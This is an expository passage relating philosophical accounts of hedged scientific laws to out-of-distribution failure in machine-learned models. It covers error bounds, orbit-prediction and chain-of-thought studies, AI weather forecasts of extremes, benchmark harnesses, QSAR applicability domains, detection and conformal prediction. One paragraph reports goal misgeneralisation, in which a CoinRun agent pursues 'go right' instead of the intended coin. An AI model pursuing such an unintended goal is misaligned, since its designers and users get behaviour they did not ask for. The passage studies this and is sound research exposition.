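Lange answers the dilemma by arguing that people who use a hedged law share an understanding of what counts as a disturbance. Under the law of definite proportions, a compound always contains its elements in the same proportions by mass. Ruby is an exception, because chromium atoms replace varying numbers of its aluminium atoms. Someone who understands this can see that olivine, in which magnesium and iron replace each other, is the same kind of exception. By contrast, a runner who claims to be able to run a four-minute mile, fails, and then blames the failure on its being the third Sunday in March has made no definite claim.

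Earman and Roberts worry that a scientific community could quietly change its mind about what counts as a disturbance whenever a prediction failed. Lange replies that explicit wording would not prevent this, since chemists who had written "except in polymers" could still have stretched "polymer" to cover DNA. He is right that no wording can prevent bad faith, but with a written list an outsider can at least notice the change.

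Lange also holds that a law need only be reliable enough for its purpose, so ecologists can discover the area law without knowing every influence on an island's species. He calls a set of laws stable for a science if they would remain reliable in every imagined situation that is consistent with them and of interest to that science. If the Caribbean island of Montserrat were half its size, the area law should still apply. If the earth had no magnetic field, cosmic rays might have prevented life, but that possibility does not concern island biogeography. Lange concludes that the area law could survive some violations of the laws of physics. It would still hold if birds had organs that slightly weakened gravity, since small islands would still be smaller targets.

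The difficulty is deciding what falls within a science's interests. Lange excludes deliberate human interference with where species live, but he mentions planning nature reserves as a use of the area law. People often create these reserve "islands" by clearing the land around them. He admits that island biogeography may turn out to have no laws, if too many influences matter on each island.

### Changing one thing at a time

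Woodward (2002), in *There is No Such Thing as a Ceteris Paribus Law*, rejects the search for a meaning of "other things being equal". He thinks philosophers adopted hedged laws because they wrongly assumed that every explanation needs a law. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, he proposes that a generalisation can explain something if it is invariant, meaning that it would still hold under a relevant class of changes. Invariance comes in degrees, and an invariant generalisation can have exceptions.

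The relevant changes are interventions, which change X without changing anything else that affects Y, except through X. A relation Y = f(X) is invariant if f correctly predicts Y for at least two values of X set by intervention. Lange objects that this minimum is too low to separate laws from accidents. Woodward can answer that a relation is more useful if it holds over more values, but he then has to state how many values and which ones, so his account works best when the relation has a stated range.

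The area law, with other things equal, concerns what would happen to the number of species if an island's area changed and nothing else did. Surveys of existing islands cannot easily show this, because large islands usually have more kinds of habitat as well. In the 1970s the ecologist Daniel Simberloff cut away parts of small mangrove islands in the Florida Keys, where the habitat was much the same throughout. The islands he shrank lost species of insects and other arthropods, while an island he left alone did not. The result supports a real effect of area without requiring a list of everything else that might affect an island. But his islands were small clumps of trees, so the result is weak evidence of how many reptile species Jamaica would lose if it were half the size.

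## How learned models fail outside their training data

We can infer little about Jamaica from Simberloff's mangrove islands, because Jamaica is much larger than any of them. Machine learning has the same difficulty. A learned model is a formula with adjustable numbers, sometimes billions, which a computer sets by reducing the formula's errors on examples. The model will then give an answer for almost any input, including one quite unlike the examples.

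The training distribution is the probability distribution from which a model's training examples come. It describes which inputs and correct answers occur, and how often. Distribution shift occurs when the model is used on cases from a different distribution. These cases are called out-of-distribution, and the model's average error on them is its out-of-distribution error. The training distribution resembles the range over which a law has been examined, but frequency matters more for a learned model. If one training example in a million shows a violent storm, violent storms are within the range, but the model may have learned almost nothing about them.

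### A curve through three readings

Suppose that someone measures the density of water, in kg per cubic metre, as 999.70 at 10 °C, 998.21 at 20 °C and 995.65 at 30 °C. Only one quadratic curve passes through all three readings. If t is the temperature, it is:

density = 1000.12 + 0.0115t − 0.00535t²

The curve's error on its training data is zero. Elsewhere it does less well.

| Temperature (°C) | Curve | True density | Error |
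|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 997.064 | 997.047 | 0.017 |
| 8 | 999.870 | 999.851 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 1000.080 | 999.975 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 1000.120 | 999.843 | 0.277 |

At 8 °C, just outside the readings, the curve is about as accurate as it is within their range. At 0 °C, the error is about sixteen times as large as at 25 °C. The curve's maximum density is near 1 °C instead of 4 °C, so between those temperatures it wrongly implies that water expands when warmed.

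The readings are accurate, so the error comes from using a quadratic. A quadratic has the same curvature at every temperature, but the density of water curves more sharply in the cold. More readings between 10 and 30 °C would hardly change the fitted curve, but one at 40 °C would show that the curvature varies. A cubic through all four readings cuts the error at 0 °C to about 0.1.

Many curves pass through the same points, so every learning method must favour some over others. Researchers call this preference the method's inductive bias. It is easy to see in a quadratic but not in a large network.

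### How much the old error guarantees

The Ben-David bound, named after the computer scientist Shai Ben-David, limits how much worse a model can do after a shift. It applies to models that sort inputs into two classes, and error here means the share of cases that the model puts in the wrong class. For a model h:

new error of h ≤ old error of h + D + λ

D measures the distance between the two distributions. Any two rules that this kind of model could have learned will disagree at some rate on the old inputs and at some rate on the new ones, and D is the largest difference between those two rates for any such pair. λ is the smallest total of old error and new error that a single rule of this kind can achieve, so it is small if one rule would work well on both distributions.

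The proof takes four steps. Call the best shared rule h*.

1. When h is wrong about a new case, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. The new error of h is therefore at most the new error of h* plus the rate at which they disagree on new cases.
2. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on old cases by at most D.
3. When they disagree on an old case, one of them is wrong. Their rate of disagreement on old cases is therefore at most the old error of h plus the old error of h*.
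4. Putting these together gives the bound, because the two errors of h* add up to λ.

Suppose a model must learn whether water expands or contracts on warming. Each rule it could learn is a threshold, with contraction below it and expansion above. The training temperatures run evenly from 10 to 40 °C, and the model learns a threshold of 0 °C, which fits them all. The new temperatures run evenly from 0 to 40 °C. A threshold of 4 °C would be right everywhere, so λ is zero. Thresholds of 0 and 10 °C give the same predictions for all the training temperatures but different predictions for a quarter of the new ones, so D is 0.25. The upper bound on the error is therefore 25 per cent, and the true error is 10 per cent. If the new temperatures ran evenly from 0 to 10 °C, D would be 1, the bound would be 100 per cent and the true error would be 40 per cent.

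An investigator can estimate D from the inputs alone, here a list of temperatures. Estimating λ requires correct answers from the new range, as does estimating q in the amended rule of succession.

Tian (2024), in lecture slides, gives a related bound that separates a change in the inputs from a change in the rule connecting inputs with answers. Water at 2 °C is a new input, but the physics is the same. A crash in house prices changes the rule, because the same house now sells for less. A model trained before the crash will be wrong even about houses in its training data.

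### Predicting orbits without the law of force

A model can make very accurate predictions without having found the law behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions scored above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

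Kepler could also predict orbits well, using ellipses and no law of force. To find out whether the network had learned such a law, the team trained it again on about 9,000 systems, this time to predict the strength of the force on a planet. If the network already used something like Newton's law to predict positions, it should have learned this easily. A program then searched for an algebraic formula that matched the network's answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. When the team gave a much simpler method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

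These solar systems had masses and orbits like those in the training data, so the inputs had hardly changed. The network failed because the task was new. Something similar happened with networks that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When trained to reconstruct the board, they often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. Their original training had tested only next-move prediction, which did not require the whole board.

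Vafa and colleagues also gave three commercial language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with the force at ten of those positions, and asked for the remaining forces. The predictions were mostly poor. This is weaker evidence, because the test was small, the models are now old, and they were not told that the numbers were forces.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the original failure to the way Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. Each coordinate went into one of 7,000 bins, and the network started with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, its internal map of space was poor. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise to the training inputs so that the network would learn to correct small errors. They also varied how many past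 positions the network could use. With 100, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly from the network's internal values, and the force less well. With only two, they could read the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well.

Two positions leave the network little choice. If a planet is at r₀ and, a short time Δt later, at r₁, its next position is approximately:

r₂ ≈ 2r₁ − r₀ + aΔt²

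The acceleration, a, is proportional to the force. A network that predicts r₂ from r₀ and r₁ alone must therefore calculate the acceleration in some form. The experiment shows that people who know Newton's mechanics can design a network that computes the force. It is weaker evidence that a network could discover the law without such help. Vafa and colleagues also warn that a quantity may be readable from a network's internal values even if the network does not use it.

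The network that fitted ellipses predicted orbits more accurately than the one that computed forces, because using many positions made it less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing between them by their error on familiar orbits would therefore pick the network that fitted ellipses. Liu and colleagues speculate that the network that computed forces would do better in radically unfamiliar situations.

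### New combinations of familiar steps

Learned systems that act rather than predict can keep their skills in a new setting but direct them at a goal their designers did not intend. This is called goal misgeneralisation. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps to reach a coin. The coin was at the far right of every training level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping over obstacles skilfully. "Reach the coin" and "go right" fitted the training levels equally well, just as "green" and "grue" fit every emerald examined before T.

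A similar question arises when language models write out intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. A model may have learned steps it can recombine, or only the combinations it saw in training. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small language models from scratch on strings of letters, so that they knew exactly what the training data contained. One operation, here called "rotate", replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other, "shift", moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and write down the steps.

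The models got every step and every answer right on pairs of operations that appeared in their training data, but their results on new pairs were very different.

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Steps correct | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | Rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
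| Rotate–shift | Shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |

In the last row, the answers are right only because rotating and shifting give the same result in either order. The model applied the operations in the order it had learned, so it produced the wrong intermediate string but the right final one. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to match the training length.

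Zhao and colleagues conclude that this kind of reasoning is a "brittle mirage" beyond the training distribution. They support this with an upper bound on error that grows with the distance between the training and test distributions. But an upper bound cannot show that a model will fail. When the two distributions do not overlap, the bound is at least twice the largest possible loss, so every model satisfies it.

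The experiments are better evidence, and two existing models with 8 and 14 billion parameters followed similar trends after further training on the same tasks. Adding only about 15 examples of the new kind to every 100,000 was generally enough for the model to generalise quickly. The original training data had very little variety. Two operations form only four pairs, and the data covered three of them, which is little evidence about how operations combine in general.

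Broader training gives better results. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models saw some operations only in single-step examples but used them accurately in nine-step sequences. Models trained on three-step chains, or on a mix of three- and five-step chains, also did well on longer ones. Without written steps, the models failed. On a sorting task in *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), 92 per cent of out-of-distribution answers were correct when the model wrote out its steps, compared with 18 per cent when it did not. On another task in the same study, both versions failed.

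A likely explanation is that written steps turn one unfamiliar problem into several familiar ones. A nine-step problem may be unlike anything in the training data even when each step is ordinary. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines a model's error on inputs that never occur in training, because learning appears to be possible even there when the steps are written out. If this explanation is right, Zhao and colleagues found what happens when a model has not learned the steps separately, a narrower conclusion than their title suggests.

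### Storms and records

Weather is a more practical test, because forecasters most need warning of conditions that are rare or absent in their archives. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed all tropical cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale, from weather records for 1979 to 2015 and trained a model called FourCastNet on the rest. They then tested it on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. It could not forecast these storms accurately, although its forecasts of global weather were about as accurate as those of a version trained on all the data. Such storms are a tiny part of the world's weather, so the failure hardly affected average accuracy.

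The team also trained the model without strong cyclones from one ocean region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. The model still showed some ability to forecast strong storms there, having learned from storms elsewhere.

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models with a leading forecast based on the equations of the atmosphere. The AI models underestimated how often new records for heat, cold and wind would occur and how far they would exceed the old ones. The errors grew with the size of the record, which suggests that the models failed to extrapolate.

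Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, object that even an ideal forecast could fail this test. Suppose that the local record is 41 °C and that tomorrow's high will be either 38 or 42 °C, with equal probability. The single forecast with the smallest average squared error is 40 °C. It is 2 degrees too low on days that break the record and 2 degrees too high on the others. An investigator who looks only at record days will find that the forecast always underestimates, even though it is the best single forecast by this measure.

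A fairer test is whether a forecast gives the right probability of a record. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI systems that produce many possible forecasts for the same day with the European weather centre's physics-based equivalent, over land in 2022. The AI systems did better on heat and cold records at almost every record-breaking margin and at every range from two to ten days. For wind, their advantage shrank as the records became more extreme. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, also found the AI systems better at forecasting record heat in every region studied, and checked the result against weather station readings. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) reports, from a study of 178 tropical cyclones, that two operational AI models improved on the physics-based forecasts by more near cyclones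 than globally.

The later studies have weakened the case against AI forecasts of record weather, especially heat, but some doubts remain. The AI systems do better on heat partly because the physics-based system predicts extreme records too often. Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that, for single forecasts of 2020, the ranking of models could reverse when they changed the dataset they treated as the truth.

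The newer results are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues, who removed a whole kind of storm from the training data. A record temperature in Seattle may be ordinary in Phoenix, so the training data can include similar temperatures even if Seattle has never had them. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* applies this idea to Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024, examining whether a model can forecast a regional extreme from comparable events elsewhere.

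### What counts as outside

In materials science, many tests are closer to the training data than they look. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, removed all the compounds of one element, or all those with a certain crystal structure, from the training data and tested models on the removed compounds. The models did well on most of more than 700 such tasks. Most of the test compounds were surrounded by training compounds in the numerical descriptions that the models used, so the task was interpolation. Removing every compound of iron, for instance, leaves those of cobalt and nickel, its neighbours in the periodic table. Where the test compounds did lie outside the training data, the models did poorly, and more training data helped little or made things worse.

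A case can also exceed the range of the training data without coming from a different distribution. If n cases come from one distribution, the probability that the next falls between the smallest and largest so far on a given measurement is (n − 1)/(n + 1). With 10,000 cases and 10,000 independent measurements of each, the probability that it does so on every measurement is:

(9,999/10,001)^10,000 ≈ 0.14

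About 86 per cent of ordinary new cases would therefore set a record on some measurement. Most of these records do not affect the right answer. A record matters only when the answer depends on that measurement, and investigators need facts about the subject to know when it does. Norton made much the same point about waxes and elements.

It is even harder to tell what lies outside the training data of a large language model, because that data includes much of the web. Zhao and colleagues concede that they cannot measure the distance between a test and a commercial model's training data, because outsiders do not know what the data contains. A newly written question may already be answered on an obscure web page, or it may combine only familiar facts in a way that nobody has written down.

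One response is to invent tasks and keep them private. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, the player must explore unfamiliar games and infer their rules and goals without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The foundation reports that the best AI model scored 0.50 per cent when the benchmark came out in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). It also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

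Astra scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning from one request to the next. Many people compared this with the 7.8 per cent scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol was using the standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that Sol scored much higher when its reasoning was retained and long histories were condensed. Some of the low scores were therefore due to the harness, much as OPERA's apparently faster-than-light neutrinos were due to a loose cable. A model that loses its earlier reasoning between moves may fail even at a familiar game.

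The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent does not depend on the change of harness, but it has at least two possible explanations. Models may have become better at working out unfamiliar rules, or developers may have trained them on more games of this sort, making the test games more familiar. Both explanations may be partly right, and outsiders cannot settle the question without knowing the training data.

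ARC Prize's observations give some support to the first. Astra wrote the mechanics of each game as logical rules in its own shorthand. A model that does this can infer a rule from its recent moves and test it on the next one, so it relies less on having seen a similar game before. Vafa's transformer had to give the forces without testing anything. But a rule drawn from a dozen moves is also an inductive generalisation, and it can fail on the next level if the game has a condition that those moves never varied.

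## Marking where a learned model can be trusted

A player who discovers that a game's rule is missing a condition can add it. This is impossible with most learned models, because the rule consists of many adjusted numbers, none of which shows when the rule applies. People therefore restrict how they use the model. They can check whether a new input resembles the training examples before accepting an answer, or attach a margin of error based on the model's past mistakes.

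### The applicability domain

Chemical regulators have a formal check of this kind. They sometimes accept predictions from a QSAR (quantitative structure–activity relationship), a model that predicts an effect of a chemical, such as its toxicity to fish, from descriptors of its molecule, such as its weight. *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004), agreed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists what should accompany such a model: a defined effect, an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, measures of how well the model fits and predicts and, if possible, an explanation in terms of mechanism.

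A model's applicability domain is the range of chemical structures and predicted values over which its predictions have a given reliability. Guidance from the OECD (2007) illustrates this with a straight line relating the narcotic effect of alcohols to their molecular weight. If chemists fit the line to ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol, then pentanol is inside the domain because its weight is within their range. Methanol and octanol are outside it because methanol is too light and octanol is too heavy.

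A common way to draw the boundary uses leverage, which measures how far a case lies from the centre of the training data. With one descriptor x, the leverage is:

h = 1/n + (x − m)²/S

Here n is the number of training cases, m is their average value of x, and S is the sum of their squared distances from m. The usual warning level for leverage is 3p/n, where p is the number of descriptors plus one. The leverages of the training cases add up to p, so the warning level is three times their average.

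Suppose an investigator fits a line to the density of water at 10, 20, 30 and 40 °C. The average temperature is 25 °C, S is 225 + 25 + 25 + 225 = 500, and the warning level is 3 × 2/4 = 1.5. The table compares this with a line fitted to 31 readings, one at each degree from 10 to 40 °C.

| | Four readings | 31 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Warning level | 1.5 | 0.194 |
| Leverage at 8 °C | 0.828 (inside) | 0.149 (inside) |
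| Leverage at 2 °C | 1.308 (inside) | 0.246 (outside) |
| Range the rule accepts | 0 to 50 °C | 5 to 45 °C |

With four readings, the rule accepts 2 °C, where water contracts on warming. With 31 readings, it rejects 2 °C and accepts 8 °C. This is correct only by luck, because the calculation uses the temperatures and not the densities. The rule would set the same limits for mercury, which keeps expanding well outside them.

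The OECD guidance gives a real example of a model that predicts toxicity to the fathead minnow from one descriptor and was trained on 86 chemicals. The warning level is 3 × 2/86, or about 0.07. Six of the training chemicals and two of the eight test chemicals exceed it.

A model can still fail for a chemical with low leverage. In one series of aldehydes, toxicity is related to a chemical's tendency to dissolve in octanol (an oily alcohol) rather than water, but the relation fails above ten carbon atoms because the larger molecules act by a different mechanism. Esters can become drastically more toxic when a halogen atom is in a particular position, because they then react with large molecules in the animal's body. When chemists find several such cases, the OECD advises them to refine the model or write a rule excluding those chemicals. An exclusion rule limits the model to certain conditions,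 much as chemists limited the law of liquefaction to gases below their critical temperature.

Knowing the mechanism can also widen a model's domain. Phenols and anilines belong to different chemical classes but can affect aquatic animals in the same way, so one model can cover both. This agrees with Mill's view that we can extend a law to any case where its causes operate.

Under the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), regulators should normally disregard a prediction that is clearly outside the model's domain. The framework also notes that a narrower domain generally improves a model's measured performance. A developer could therefore raise that score by excluding difficult chemicals, so regulators need to know how much the domain covers as well as how accurate the model is within it.

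### Detecting unfamiliar images

A photograph has no short list of descriptors with obvious ranges. Researchers instead calculate a score from the network's output or internal values and reject images whose score suggests they are out-of-distribution. The system can then abstain from answering and pass the image to a person.

Such a detector can err by rejecting a familiar image or accepting an unfamiliar one. Researchers often hold one of these error rates at 5 per cent and report the other. They also report the AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, which would be 50 per cent for guessing. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared older detectors with their own on four standard image collections. The detector with the best figure in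 one column of their results table is sometimes not the best in another.

| Training images | Best AUROC | Lowest error rate with the other held at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.46% | 27.52% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.22% | 50.55% |
| ImageNet-200 | 89.68% | 37.06% |
| ImageNet-1K | 88.71% | 36.81% |

Training a more accurate classifier does not reliably improve detection. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks that had the same architecture and training images but different training methods. Detection improved with accuracy up to about 76 per cent, the level of the standard network, and then tended to get slightly worse. No detector was best for every network.

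Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, think the scores measure the wrong thing. A network may give a very uncertain classification of an ordinary photograph because the photograph contains two objects, or classify an aeroplane as a cat with high confidence because it has learned only what separates cats from dogs. In one experiment, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A detector based on the network's internal features had an AUROC of 53.7 per cent, barely better than chance, because training had never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats.

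Across 14 networks, detectors based on uncertainty that were set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 incoming images are unfamiliar. At those rates, the system would wrongly answer for more than 300 of them. It would abstain on fewer than 200 unfamiliar images and 475 familiar ones, so most of the images passed to a person would be familiar.

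The choice of test images also affects the results. *ClusterMine* (2025) reports that Places, a common source of supposedly unfamiliar images, has about 60 per cent content overlap with the training classes. Of the methods it compared, the one that scored highest on Places scored lowest on a hand-picked collection with almost no overlap.

### Why detection needs assumptions

A detector's training data contains only familiar examples, so it does not show what the detector should reject. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs for every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. One obstacle is overlap, because the same input can then come from either distribution. But *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves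 that detection can remain unlearnable when the distributions do not overlap, even with no fixed limit on the number of examples.

Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many pairs of distributions. For instance, a hundred readings between 10 and 40 °C might come from a distribution that occasionally includes 5 °C or from one that never does. A detector must treat 5 °C the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. More readings could resolve this ambiguity but would leave others.

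Detection becomes learnable under suitable assumptions. Suppose we know that every unfamiliar temperature is more than 3 °C from every familiar one. A detector can then safely accept anything within 3 °C of a training example and reject the rest. With more examples, it will wrongly reject fewer familiar temperatures. The 3 °C margin cannot come from the examples alone, so it is a background fact of the kind Norton thinks every induction needs.

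### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed over several decades, gives a range of answers instead of simply accepting or rejecting an input. The range contains the true answer with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. For a model that predicts a number, the procedure is:

1. Set aside 99 cases that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
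2. For each one, calculate a score that measures how badly the model did, such as the size of its error.
3. Sort the scores and find the 90th smallest, q.
4. For a new case, report the model's prediction plus or minus q.

The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally probable. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The range contains the true answer whenever the new score is no larger than q, which happens when its rank is 90 or lower, so the probability is 90/100. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, though the model's range may be too wide to be useful.

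The coverage that conformal prediction guarantees is an average over all cases. If nine cases in ten are ordinary and the predicted ranges contain the true value in 95 per cent of them, the ranges can contain it in only 45 per cent of the rest and still average 90 per cent. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee the same coverage for each particular input without assumptions about the distribution.

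The step about ranks fails when the new case is not exchangeable with the calibration cases. The quadratic curve through water's density at 10, 20 and 30 °C stays within about 0.02 kg per cubic metre of the true density between those temperatures. If all the calibration cases come from between 10 and 30 °C, q is at most about 0.02. At 0 °C the curve is wrong by nearly 0.3, so the reported range misses the true density.

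Coverage can fall sharply when a model for predicting chronic kidney disease is tested on data from a new source. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), four of five models reached the 90 per cent coverage target on test cases from the original dataset. On a demonstration sample from a hospital database, all five covered the right answer less than 25 per cent of the time, while random guessing on a yes-or-no diagnosis would be right about half the time.

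### What weighting can repair

Weighting the calibration cases can restore the guarantee if the distribution of inputs has changed but the relation between inputs and answers has not. Each case's weight is the probability of its input in the new distribution divided by its probability in the old one. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced this method in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019).

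Suppose 80 per cent of the old patients were mild cases and 20 per cent severe, and the new hospital has the opposite mixture. Each mild case then gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each severe case a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Suppose also that 80 of the 99 calibration cases are mild and 19 severe, and that the model's error is larger for every severe case than for any mild one.

Without weights, q is the tenth smallest severe error. The range then covers every mild case but only half the severe ones, which gives 90 per cent coverage in the old hospital and 60 per cent in the new one. With weights, the mild cases count for 80 × 0.25 = 20 and the severe ones for 19 × 4 = 76. A new severe case adds a weight of 4, bringing the total to 100. To reach 90 per cent of that total, we need all the mild cases and 18 severe ones, so q becomes the 18th smallest severe error. The range now covers every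 mild case and 90 per cent of severe ones, which gives 92 per cent coverage in the new hospital.

*Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out that weighting reduces the effective sample size and makes coverage more variable. A common estimate of that size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here the 99 cases have an effective sample size of 96²/309, or only about 30.

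The weights must also be known or estimated, and they are undefined for inputs that the old distribution could never produce. If every calibration reading lies between 10 and 40 °C, no weighting can make those readings represent water at 2 °C. Weighting also cannot correct for a change in the rule linking inputs to outputs, as when house prices crash.

### How far the parallel with laws goes

A learned model's success within the range examined, like a scientific law's, is little evidence of where it will begin to fail. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) studied eight supply-chain tasks with models trained on data from before February 2020. Coverage ranged from 84 to nearly 100 per cent on data from the next few months, but from 12 to 100 per cent on later data from the pandemic.

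However, measurements from inside the range, other than the success rate, sometimes do point to its edge. Water's expansion shrinks as the temperature falls towards 4 °C. Lee measured how much each model relied on its most influential input and found that models with heavier reliance tended to lose more coverage, with a rank correlation of 0.83 across the eight tasks (1 would be a perfect match in order). But one model that relied heavily on a single input lost almost no coverage, and the correlation was only 0.43 for neural networks.

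Laws seem easier to amend than networks. When chemists added a critical temperature to the law of liquefaction, its predictions for gases below that temperature did not change. Retraining a network, however, changes parameters that affect its outputs for many kinds of input. When Li and colleagues trained a network to give low-confidence predictions for a collection of outliers, it became better at detecting most kinds of unfamiliar image, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10 per cent.

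This difference applies only to learned models whose rules people cannot read, which still includes most large networks. The minnow model is a single equation, log LC50 = −0.723 log Kow − 2.159, where LC50 is the concentration that kills half the fish and Kow measures how readily the chemical dissolves in octanol rather than water. A chemist can write a condition beside it as easily as beside Boyle's law. Interpretability researchers try to recover such rules from the internal values of large networks, and Liu and colleagues could read the force on a planet from those of one network. They knew which quantity to look for, though, and finding it did not show where the network's calculation would fail.

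Scientists can also choose cases to find where a generalisation fails, as Andrews did when he compressed carbon dioxide at a series of temperatures, though astronomers could not choose Mercury's orbit. Learned models usually receive data that somebody else collected, but some choose what to try next, as GPT-6 Astra did when it explored unfamiliar games. Such choices depend on earlier results, which breaks exchangeability. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) describes a form of weighting that can keep the guarantee in this situation.

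A system that chooses which cases to test can find the limits of its model's reliability only if it picks cases that could reveal them. A system searching for the strongest drug will mostly test chemicals it predicts to be strong, and may never discover that it underestimates some of the others. People could instead direct it to test chemicals about which two well-supported models disagree. How much models differ from scientists in this respect therefore depends on how people use them.

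A detector also gives less information than a limiting condition such as a critical temperature, which marks where a law stops holding. The detector shows only that an input is unlike the training data, and the model may still be right about that input or wrong about one that resembles the data. In Lee's study, standard tests detected a shift in all eight tasks, though coverage fell by only 0.1 percentage points in one and by 77.1 in another. The size of the detected shift had almost no relation to the loss of coverage.

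Scientists, too, often notice an exception before they know its cause. Le Verrier measured Mercury's extra motion more than fifty years before Einstein explained it. The models that failed worst in Lee's study relied on transaction numbers, only about 2 per cent of which appeared in both the training data and the later data. The study suggests that this caused the failures, which researchers could test by retraining the models without the numbers and checking whether coverage still collapses.
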